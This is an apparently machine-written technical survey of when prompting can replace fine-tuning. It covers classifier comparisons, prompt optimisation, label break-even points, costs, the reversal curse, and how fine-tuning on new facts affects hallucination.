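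Training on a mixture of demonstrations gave the best results, at or near the top at every level of similarity. Some training inputs had random demonstrations, some had the most similar ones, and some had a single similar example among random ones, so the model had to identify the relevant one. Where the training data had no close match, Malu and colleagues sometimes created one by paraphrasing the input. For the database queries, training with similar demonstrations alone did not reduce performance on dissimilar cases, because the set of labelled examples was so small that even the most similar ones were often unrelated.

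## Text classification and whether a prompt can replace a trained classifier

Sorting text into fixed classes is one of the main uses of fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models have usually done better at it than prompted ones, but much of that evidence comes from models that are now several years old. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, repeated the comparison with a current model. They took 24 published papers, replaced each paper's own classifier or scoring method with a prompted model, and scored the model by the paper's own rules.

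### A prompted model in place of published classifiers

Their model was Jev, which the company TypeSafe announced in September 2026. Jev is a typed decision model: it reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. For the shop, a request and its result might look like this:

```
Text:      You charged my card twice for the same kettle.
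Question:  Which class does this message belong to?
           billing   - about a charge, an invoice or a refund
           delivery  - about where a parcel is or when it will come
           fault     - about a product that is broken or incomplete
Result:    billing 0.96   delivery 0.01   fault 0.03
```

Jev's probabilities cover only the listed answers, so no probability goes to other words. The answers can be up to 255 named options, yes or no, or a scale of 2 to 10 ordered levels.

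Users don't need to train Jev, but its developer, TypeSafe, has probably done a good deal of training. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, weights or training data (*Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, 2026), but several open models with the same interface are language models that their developers fine-tuned to answer the same kind of questions. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) found that this training made one of them, Kev-9B, 12 to 15 points more accurate than its base model on two benchmarks.

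Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 papers from four language-processing conferences and chose 24 before seeing any model output, deliberately including 15 that looked hard. They wrote each question from the paper's label definitions, annotation guidelines or published prompt, included no worked examples, and tuned nothing on the test labels. One paper had no comparable test data, so the 46 English test sets come from the other 23.

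A published method counted as replaced if Jev scored no more than 0.5 points below it on the paper's main measure. Jev replaced the method on 12 of the 46 test sets. On 17 others it fell short but at least roughly matched the paper's prompted language model or, where the paper had none, reached at least 80% of the published score. It did worse than that on the remaining 17. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score. The median cost was five cents per 1,000 items.

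The 0.5-point rule does not account for sampling noise, so Šuppa and Kopčan also tested each difference for significance. Jev scored significantly above the published score on 8 test sets and significantly below it on 30. The other 8 were inconclusive, and they include 4 of the 12 replacements.

The most important factor is whether the published method was trained on the paper's human labels. Jev replaced the method on all eight test sets where it was not, but on only four of the 38 where it was. Two of those four methods were trained on only a few examples (5-shot and 50-shot). The other two used the full training data, and Jev tied one and beat the other by 0.6 points. The overall count of 12 replacements in 46 test sets therefore overstates how often a prompt can replace a fine-tuned classifier.

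The same distinction makes it hard to tell whether yes/no tasks suit prompting. Jev replaced the published method on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300, but all five successes came from two projects that had not trained on human labels for the task. On the sixth, where the task is to judge whether advice on Reddit is safe, the published method had been trained on the labels, and Jev scored 18.1 points lower.

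### A success and a failure

One of the two projects was PiNose, a 2024 method for judging whether a statement or a short answer to a factual question is true. Its developers trained it on how consistently a language model answers, not on human labels. On 1,000 true and false statements, Jev had an AUC of 96.9 and PiNose 86.6. AUC here is the chance, in percent, that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one. The meaning of "true" in such a task is clear without written rules, and a model that knows more facts will do better.

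DREsS, a collection of essays by learners of English, had a very different result. A course instructor had graded each essay from 1.0 to 5.0 in half-point steps for content, organisation and language. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

where D_observed is the average squared difference between the model's grade and the instructor's, and D_chance is the same average after pairing the grades at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement 0. Multiplied by 100, Jev's kappa was 20.6, that of the paper's prompted language model 30.4, and that of its trained model 69.1. Šuppa and Kopčan had to rebuild the split between training and test essays, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 48.5 points.

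The rubric requires strong reasons and examples for the top content grade, but it gives little indication of where this instructor drew the line between 3.0 and 3.5. Prompted models also use rating scales in odd ways. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 rated most political advertisements either 1 or 8 on a nine-point scale of negativity. Fine-tuned models, some a hundredth the size of the largest prompted ones, matched or beat prompting after training on as few as 1,000 labelled pairs.

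The scale accounts for only part of Jev's failure, however. Šuppa and Kopčan used 400 labelled essays to adjust the cut-offs between grades, which raised kappa by 7 to 14 points on the three rubrics, but Jev still scored at least 30 points below the trained model on each.

### Labels that follow an unstated convention

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. They attributed 18 of these shortfalls to an annotation convention, a rule that the annotators followed but that the label's name does not express. For instance, one dataset sorts hateful posts into six types, and its annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the name's literal meaning and gave this label to 85 test posts, while the annotators gave it to 150, so Jev missed at least 65.

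A model trained on the labels can pick up such a rule without anyone writing it down. Rafe and Das found an example in a collection of social media posts, where each post's emotion label came from a hashtag. Two small open decision models reached about 80% accuracy on it and Jev 50%. Both small models had been trained on other posts from the same collection. Neither had been trained on a second dataset, of Reddit comments with emotion labels that human raters had agreed on, and there all three models scored between 60% and 62%. The small models had evidently learned how posts in the first collection were labelled, and were no better than Jev at recognising emotion elsewhere.

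If missing conventions cause the errors, adding them to the question should help. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this by taking 65 sentences that stated a convention from questions written by an automatic search and adding them to the original questions. This raised the score by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), while the complete questions from the search raised it by 14.4. Deleting the sentences from the search's questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, which was not significantly worse than deleting the same amount of other text. On EZ-STANCE, where the task is to decide whether a tweet is for or against something, adding three sentences raised the score from 61.8 to 71.4, but on several other datasets the added sentences made little difference.

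This is modest support for an explanation meant to account for more than half of the shortfalls. A language model drafted the list of causes, and one of the researchers checked it. One reason for attributing a shortfall to a convention was that an optimised question stating the convention had scored better, so the diagnosis partly depends on the search for better questions.

Another difficulty appears in TB-Dense, a dataset where the task is to order two events from a news story. Annotators chose "vague" unless they were 80% confident that the writer intended a particular order. Jev's original question quoted this rule, but Jev scored only 54.4, compared with 68.6 for the paper's method. Other researchers have found that Jev can follow an option's name over its definition, so it may not have applied the rule. It is also hard to learn from one sentence what a particular group of annotators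 counted as 80% confidence.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had earlier suggested unstated conventions as an exploratory explanation for errors in rating essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. On essays by learners of English, Jev gave the same grade as the human raters 15% of the time. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model given the same criteria, agreed with them 51% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Decider's training on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples from other datasets may have helped, but Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain the difference.

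The evidence suggests that labelled examples contain information missing from the written definitions about how annotators apply the labels, and that only some of this information can be put into words.

Four other shortfalls came from very large sets of labels, such as 737 techniques that computer attackers use, which Jev knew only from their names and descriptions. Another came from Jev rounding its probabilities to two decimals. In that case, a system for virtual assistants had to list possible intents for each request and could leave out the right one at most 1% of the time. On 1.8% of the items used to set up the system, the right intent's probability rounded to zero. The system therefore listed every intent for every request and scored zero, although Jev's first choice was correct 92.6% of the time.

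Other models had results similar to Jev's. Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same questions to decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft. Of the test sets where a convention was the suspected cause, all three scored below the published method on every one they were run on.

### How prompt optimisation works

Researchers usually tune their own classifiers, so a fair comparison should tune the prompt as well. A widely used method for this is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced. It uses a language model to rewrite the prompt and labelled examples to check whether each rewrite is an improvement:

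1. Divide the labelled examples into a feedback set, for finding mistakes, and a validation set, for comparing prompts. Score the starting prompt on the validation set.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool of those kept so far.
3. Run it on a few feedback examples. Record the model's reasoning and answers, the scores and any written explanation of the errors.
4. Show this record to a language model, which diagnoses the errors and rewrites the prompt.
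5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it beats the old one, score it on the validation set and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Suppose the shop's prompt sorts "My parcel never came and I want my money back" under billing, but the shop's rule puts it under delivery. Given this error, the language model might add the sentence "If the customer wants a refund because a parcel was lost, choose delivery." The new prompt stays in the pool if it classifies more of the few examples correctly.

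In step 2, GEPA sometimes chooses a prompt other than the one with the best average, because repeated small edits to one prompt can lead to a dead end. Suppose prompt A is right on validation examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B on 3 and 4, and prompt C only on 3. GEPA excludes C because A is also right on 3 and on two other examples, but it keeps B because only B is right on 4. A is among the best prompts on three examples and B on two, so GEPA chooses A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5.

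Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights according to a score for each attempt. GEPA outperformed it by 6% on average across six tasks, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. The comparison did not include fine-tuning on correct answers, the usual way to train a classifier.

Šuppa and Kopčan adapted the idea to decision models. Their search starts from the original question and versions that a language model wrote using only the task definition. In each of four rounds, a language model is given the four best questions and eight of the worst errors, and generates 20 new variants. A variant can change the type of question or give Jev eight similar labelled examples. For TB-Dense, one run of the search replaced the long guidelines with short, literal options such as "The <e2> event was over before the <e1> event began." The score rose from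 54.4 to 62.4, with about 40% fewer input tokens.

The search differs from GEPA mainly in how it scores a question. GEPA checks whether the model's chosen answer is right, while Šuppa and Kopčan first fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes Jev's probabilities as its input. Suppose Jev gives "fault" a probability of 0.3 for messages about faults and 0.1 for all others. It never chooses "fault", so GEPA would give the question a poor score, but a cut-off at 0.2 separates the messages perfectly. On eight tasks, ordinary GEPA closed 35% to 40% of the gap between Jev's original score and the published one, and this search closed 72%. GEPA closed 66% when Šuppa and Kopčan added demonstrations and calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to the labelled data.

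Much of the benefit of "prompt optimisation" here therefore comes from a small trained classifier on top of the prompt. In the TB-Dense run, this classifier had 42 trained parameters. Jev's weights stay unchanged, but the method still learns from labels much as an ordinary classifier does.

### What 500 labels buy

To compare the methods on equal data, Šuppa and Kopčan used 13 tasks on which Jev's prompt alone had fallen short. The three DREsS rubrics count as separate tasks. Each method could use up to 500 training labels, and all but simple calibration also had a validation set of 376 to 1,000 examples. The measure was the share of the gap closed:

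(new score − prompt-only score) / (published score − prompt-only score)

On EZ-STANCE, for example, Jev's prompt alone scored 60.7, its optimised questions 77.0 and the paper's method 81.2. The optimised questions therefore closed 80% of the gap between the prompt and the paper's method (16.3 of 20.5 points). The table gives the median over all 13 tasks. The encoders are BERT-type models, and the LoRA runs used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights.

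| Method | Gap closed | Tasks where it reached the published score | Median cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with calibration | 23% | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
| Jev with calibration and optimised questions | 72% | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

The difference between the optimised questions and the encoders is less certain than it appears from the medians. The two did not differ significantly on nine of the 13 tasks. Encoder training was unstable on TB-Dense, and on the other tasks the two approaches' average scores were within two points of each other. The optimised questions' 72% has a 95% interval of 41% to 97%.

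LoRA's lead over the optimised questions is firmer. It averaged 3.7 points, and LoRA was significantly ahead on six tasks and behind on none. Some of this lead could come from the choice of model, since LoRA was used on Qwen and the questions were run on Jev. But Šuppa and Kopčan also ran the questions on Qwen, with the logistic regression refitted, and LoRA scored higher on all 13 tasks, significantly so on eight. This second comparison somewhat favours LoRA, because the questions had been optimised for Jev.

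Two features of the experiment could make the optimised questions look better than they are. First, Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search on eight of the 13 tasks, including the test data. They added the other five by a fixed rule once the search was final, and the median on those five was again 72%. Second, the experiment used more than 500 labelled examples, counting the validation set. With the questions already fixed, the logistic regression closed 61% of the gap using 100 labels, but finding those questions had required the full set.

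Rafe and Das reached a similar conclusion with larger training sets. A fine-tuned encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, beat Jev by 95.3% to 91.3% on requests with 150 possible intents, by 95.0% to 82.1% on Banking-77, and by 75.6% to 60.4% on emotions in Reddit comments. On the 150 intents, however, a prompted Gemma-4-31B reached 94.2%, which was not significantly different from the encoder's score, so fine-tuning does not always improve much on prompting, even with plenty of labels.

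### Break-even points

The 500-label experiment does not show how few labels would be enough. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, looked for the number of labels at which fine-tuning starts to beat prompting. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on eight tasks, increasing the training set from ten examples to the full dataset, and prompted six larger models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how much the number of labels needed differs between tasks than of how many a project needs today.

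Average scores don't show how much a result depends on chance, such as which examples are in the training set or the prompt. Pecher and colleagues therefore repeated fine-tuning 100 times and most prompted experiments 20 times, and defined a second, stricter break-even point, where the fine-tuned model's mean minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation. If fine-tuning scores 90 ± 3 and prompting scores 86 ± 2, fine-tuning is ahead on average but fails the stricter test, because 87 is less than 88.

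The table gives the number of labels that fine-tuning needed, using the best model for each method.

| Dataset and task | Classes | To beat zero-shot prompts | To beat few-shot prompts | To beat few-shot prompts by the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, a user's intent | 7 | 30 | 50 | never |
| DBPedia, topic | 14 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| TREC, type of question | 6 | 30 | 250 | 600 |
| AG News, news topic | 4 | 40 | 300 | 800 |
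| MRPC, same meaning or not | 2 | 350 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA, grammatical or not | 2 | 350 | 500 | never |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 | never |
| SST2, positive or negative | 2 | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |

Pecher and colleagues summarise their results as an average of about 100 labels, but that figure is a poor guide to any one task. In the few-shot column, the numbers range from 50 to 9,000, with a median of about 340. On tasks where fine-tuning passes the stricter test, it needs 1.9 to 2.7 times as many labels. On SNIPS, fine-tuning took the lead after 50 labels, but even with the full set of about 15,000, its lead was not clearly larger than the variation between runs. Someone who runs each method once on a task like this could easily pick the worse one.

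Fine-tuning needed the most labelled examples to overtake prompting on tasks with two classes, whereas Bertsch and colleagues found that many-shot prompting did especially well on tasks with many classes. Differences in the experiments may explain this. Bertsch and colleagues used much longer prompts and included tasks with far more classes, while Pecher and colleagues had at most 14 classes and models that could take in far fewer examples. Pecher and colleagues also suspect that some datasets were in the larger models' pretraining data, which would increase the number of labelled examples fine-tuning needs to win. Llama 3, for example, did unusually well on SNIPS but poorly on AG News and SST2.

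### News and harmful posts in five languages

*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025, published at the ICWSM conference in 2026) compares fine-tuning with several kinds of prompt on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. The prompted models had 7 to 12 billion weights and are well behind today's best.

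The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompt on the datasets where both are discussed, sometimes by a wide margin. On two datasets of articles labeled by political leaning, with 17,403 and 45,066 training articles, fine-tuned models reached F1 scores of about 0.79 and 0.80, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning reached at most 0.42 and 0.47. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

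Maggini and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that fine-tuning "consistently outperforms" prompting, but some models scored higher with prompting on some datasets. On a dataset of strongly partisan articles with only 645 training examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.68 after fine-tuning and 0.75 with a detailed prompt. On partisan headlines, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.78 after fine-tuning on 1,999 examples and 0.81 with nine demonstrations in the prompt. As with the break-even points, prompting can do better than fine-tuning when labeled examples are scarce.

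The benchmark also tested the effect of stating conventions in the prompt. A political scientist helped write a codebook of definitions and rules, with examples, for each task. The codebooks helped most models on harmful tweets but generally lowered performance on political leaning. On Spanish fake news, a shorter expert definition lowered Qwen's F1 by 0.275, possibly because it conflicted with the definition the model uses when the prompt gives none.

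### Speed and cost in use

Speed and request volume, as well as accuracy, can be reasons to train a classifier. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, describes a trained classifier that checks content for violations of the company's pricing and payments policy. It handles thousands of requests a minute and has to answer within 200 milliseconds because it runs before the content is published.

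Fine-tuning Gemma4-E2B, a model with 2 billion effective weights, on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 for detecting violations from 0.563 to 0.902. Its median response time stayed at 35 milliseconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted through their vendors' services, took about 900 milliseconds. With a 400-word prompt, 82% of the items that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged were real violations, and it caught 96% of all violations, for an F1 of 0.88. Expanding the prompt to 2,700 words, with worked examples and common mistakes, added one to three points. This brought the best prompted models roughly level with the fine-tuned one, but prompting was far too slow for the task.

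It was also about a hundred times as expensive at Airbnb's volume. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while vendors charge for each request, so the two prompted models were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. Jev was the most accurate ready-made model that answered in under 100 milliseconds, but it cost nearly five times as much as the GPU.

Gibson and Elmalaha compare only the cost of running the models. Fine-tuning also has a one-off cost, F, for labelling and training. If one use costs c_prompt with the prompted model and c_tuned with the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning pays for itself after N uses:

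N = F / (c_prompt − c_tuned)

The costs are given only as multiples of the GPU's, so suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour and a prompted model costs the same at 20 requests a minute. Each prompted request then costs $2 / 1,200, or $0.00167. A trained classifier running on the GPU at 2,000 requests a minute handles 120,000 an hour, so each request costs $0.000017. If a company had to buy 300,000 labels at ten cents each, the upfront cost F would be about $30,000, and N, the number of requests needed to recover it, would be about 18 million. At 2,000 requests a minute, that takes just over six days.

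Suppose the shop gets only 100 messages a day and spends $100 on 1,000 labels and $3 on a LoRA training run. A GPU of its own would cost $48 a day, or $0.48 a message, so c_tuned would exceed c_prompt and fine-tuning would never pay for itself. If a hosting service ran the fine-tuned model for $0.0002 a message, N would be $103 / $0.00147, or about 70,000 messages, which is almost two years' worth. Any change to the labelling rule in that time would require new labels and add to F. Even at that price, the fine-tuned model would never pay for itself compared with Jev, which costs about $0.00005 a message.

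This calculation assumes that both models are equally accurate. Suppose fine-tuning prevents five errors per 100 messages, and each error costs the shop $1 of an employee's time. That saves $0.05 a message, far more than either model costs to run. Adding this saving to the denominator lowers N to about 2,000 messages, or three weeks, whether the alternative is Jev or the more expensive prompted model. For a business with little traffic, preventing errors can matter much more than the price of each request.

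## New facts learned by training or read in the prompt

Besides a skill such as classification, an organisation may want a model to use facts that were not in its pretraining data, such as which supplier makes which kettle. Here too, it can either train the model on the relevant documents or put them in the prompt. The model can usually repeat the facts with either method, but the methods differ in what else it can do with them.

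### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. In one set of 30 facts the description came first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"), and in another set of 30 the name came first. Every fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers then asked about each fact in both directions, using wordings that were not in the training data:

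| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Scoring doesn't explain the zeros, because when given a description from the name-first set, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training data. This held for all four sizes of GPT-3 tested, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Adding a third set of facts that appeared in both orders didn't help, though it might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed.

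Next-token training explains the result fairly well. For a sentence in which a name A comes before a description B, training raises

log p(A) + log p(B | A)

Neither term contains p(A | B), the probability of the name once the model has read the description. Bayes' rule gives p(A | B) = p(B | A) · p(A) / p(B), but a language model does not apply this rule. It computes each prediction directly from the preceding text, and training changes the weights only to improve the predictions made on the training text. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's internal representation of A, but does not add information about A to its representation of B.

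They offered this only as a sketch, but later work supports it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model restore them. Reversal worked only if the training made the model predict the first entity as well. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact it could use both ways. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had also supplied the missing direction, by training on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-weight model from near zero to 50% on reversals, so the failure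 is not a fixed limit of next-token models.

Models also show signs of the same problem with facts learned in pretraining. When asked about 1,000 real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time. Given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. This evidence is weaker because they did not know how often GPT-4's training text stated the facts in each order.

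However, GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. Both names are then in the text it reads, and it can use one to find the other.

### The same facts in the training set and in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this observation in a controlled comparison. They presented four collections of invented facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts very long prompts, either as fine-tuning data or all together in the prompt.

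| Dataset | What the model gets | What the test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. | The name, given the film |
| Nonsense comparisons | Femp are more dangerous than glon. | Whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp. All troff are glon. | How yomp and troff are related (all troff are yomp) |
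| Hierarchy | Gruds are abmes. Abmes are rony. | Whether gruds are rony |

The celebrities come from the reversal-curse study. There are 100 comparisons and 69 syllogisms, and the hierarchy is much larger. For it, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that gruds are dogs, abmes are mammals and rony means warm-blooded. They spread the facts over 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. A model can't answer from its pretraining, but the facts are related to each other as real ones are.

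On the celebrity reversals, prompting scored near the maximum and plain fine-tuning scored near zero. The test offered four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. Fine-tuning scored lower than that because the model always preferred names that had followed a description in training. Its near-zero score therefore reflects both a missing fact and a learned preference for the wrong names.

Prompting had a smaller lead over fine-tuning on the nonsense comparisons. On the syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better than fine-tuning. A model can answer some syllogisms correctly without logic, because training on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may lead it to associate X with Z. That association gives wrong answers when "all" is changed to "some".

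In the hierarchy, the gap was even smaller, and fine-tuned models got some reversals right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts provide another way to infer them. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has some basis for concluding that eagles are birds, even if it has never seen that sentence. In the hardest test, the training set gave only a category's parent, and the model had to infer everything else from that fact. Both methods did poorly, and prompting was barely better.

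These results are consistent with fine-tuning's lead on the invented grammars, because the grammar test measured what training had taught directly, the probability of a string. Here the model has to reverse a fact or combine it with another. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) hypothesizes that fine-tuned models find this hard because fine-tuning tends to put new facts in a network's early or very late layers, where they support direct recall, while multi-step reasoning takes place in the middle layers. Copying the internal representation of a fact into other layers restored much of the missing ability.

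### How fair the comparison is

Lampinen and colleagues scored every answer by forced choice, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a few candidate answers without showing them to the model. Forced choice is easier than writing the answer, which Berglund and colleagues required, so the two sets of scores can't be compared. Forced-choice scores are also a weak guide to how often a user would get a correct reply.

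The two methods did not always get the same data. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained a random eighth of the documents, because longer prompts made the model worse. Fine-tuning used all 2,200 articles, while the prompt contained 275. A fact that appears in only one article had a 12.5% chance of being in the prompt, and a fact that appears in ten had a 74% chance. Facts missing from the prompt may partly explain why prompting had only a small lead on the hierarchy and did poorly on categories with a single fact.

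When Lampinen and colleagues gave the fictional celebrities nonsense names, prompting did considerably worse on the same reversals, so its advantage could be larger for ordinary documents. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, however, prompting fell behind plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The researchers tested no other model family and no reasoning models, and both Gemini models are now old.

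An exploratory test gave a similar result when the model had to learn a procedure instead of facts. The procedure was an invented operation on formulas, loosely modelled on differentiation. Prompting did better with few examples but barely improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training set

Inferences that a model draws from facts in its prompt can be used as training data. Lampinen and colleagues generated such inferences in two ways. In the first, they gave the model one sentence at a time and asked it to rephrase and reverse it, so that "trillips are taller than zax" yields "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, they put the entire training set in the prompt, added one document from it, and asked for everything that follows from that document in combination with the others. They then fine-tuned on the original text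 together with these inferences. When trained on a reversed sentence, the model has to predict the entity that came first in the original.

Augmented fine-tuning came close to prompting's near-perfect score on the celebrities. It beat prompting on the nonsense comparisons and many of the hierarchy tests, and did best overall on the syllogisms. The single-fact categories remained difficult. One likely reason it can beat prompting is that the model draws each inference in advance, with one document singled out, so it doesn't have to find and combine the right facts when a question arrives. Training may also make the nonsense words more familiar.

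The researchers arguably told the model what kind of question to prepare for by using a reversal as the example in the sentence-level prompt. But the prompt that uses the whole training set mentions no reversals, and it generally gave the best results on the hierarchy.

Splitting each document into separate sentences also helped when the training data was augmented. If a paraphrase appears earlier in the same document, the model can already predict the sentence that follows, so its loss on that sentence is low and it learns little from it. Without augmentation, splitting sometimes made the results worse, so the researchers left the hierarchy documents whole for plain fine-tuning.

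Augmentation also takes much more computation than plain fine-tuning. For the hierarchy, the method that uses the whole training set processes the set once for each of 2,200 documents. That is as much text to process as answering 2,200 questions with the whole set in the prompt, although caching would reduce the computation for both. The extra training adds to this computation. Prompting is likely to take less computation for a collection that changes every week or that people seldom consult.

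### New facts and errors about old ones

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model less reliable about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten few-shot prompts, and called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions, which it could answer only from its pretraining.

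The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on facts the model had known reliably fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

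Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of the damage, but neither helps someone who wants the model to learn those facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were right. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

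Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, where accuracy on known facts dropped by about 15 points. Gekhman and colleagues had earlier thought that the model was learning to answer even when it lacked the facts, because the damage spread to types of question that were absent from the training data. Kaplan and colleagues instead attribute the errors to interference between similar names, a form of forgetting.

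To test this, they taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4. Names that were part word and part code fell in between. They think a training step that links Bergadena to Greece also makes the model more likely to put every other place in Greece, in proportion to how closely that place's internal representation resembles Bergadena's. Milan's representation is close, so the model may start to put Milan in Greece.

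The experiment is strong evidence that similarity matters, but it doesn't quite rule out the older explanation. A model could also learn to guess only when a name looks like a code, and so not guess about real cities. The proposed remedy works under either explanation. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, with almost no effect on learning the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well.

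All these experiments used short answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a related effect in ordinary instruction data. They rewrote the answers in a set of crowd-written conversations so that all, half or none of the factual claims were ones that Qwen 3 4B already knew, and trained a copy of the model on each version. When the copies wrote biographies of 500 people, 51.8% of the claims were correct for the copy trained only on known claims, 39.5% for the copy trained on half and 39.1% for the copy trained on none. The relation is not linear here, since going from none to half made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from caution. The copy trained only on known claims refused to write 214 of the biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, although each training set had the same number of refusals. It also produced fewer correct claims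 in total than the copy trained on half.

### Training on instructions instead of examples

A document can describe a procedure as well as a fact. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, asked whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure by training on its description, with no examples of it in use. Their main test used short, randomly generated Python functions with made-up names. A function in this style might be:

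```
def Snurg(x):
    for i in range(3):
        x = x + 4 if x > 10 else x * 2
    return x
```

The test question would ask for Snurg(3) without showing the code. The answer is 16, because x goes from 3 to 6, then 12, then 16.

Training on the code alone achieved little. It raises the probability of the function's text but doesn't require the model to run the function. A two-stage procedure worked. The model first trained on 100 functions with 30 worked executions of each, which taught it how code relates to behaviour. It then trained on the code of 100 new functions without any executions. After this, Qwen3-14B computed the new functions correctly 37% of the time, compared with zero before training.

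The paper's subtitle equates one instruction with 100 examples. After the first stage, training on a function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 executions of it. But the first stage required 3,000 executions, so the method saves examples only for someone with many procedures to teach. The second stage also needed varied wording around the code, and plain-English descriptions worked less well than Python. Putting the code in the prompt was still more reliable than training on it.

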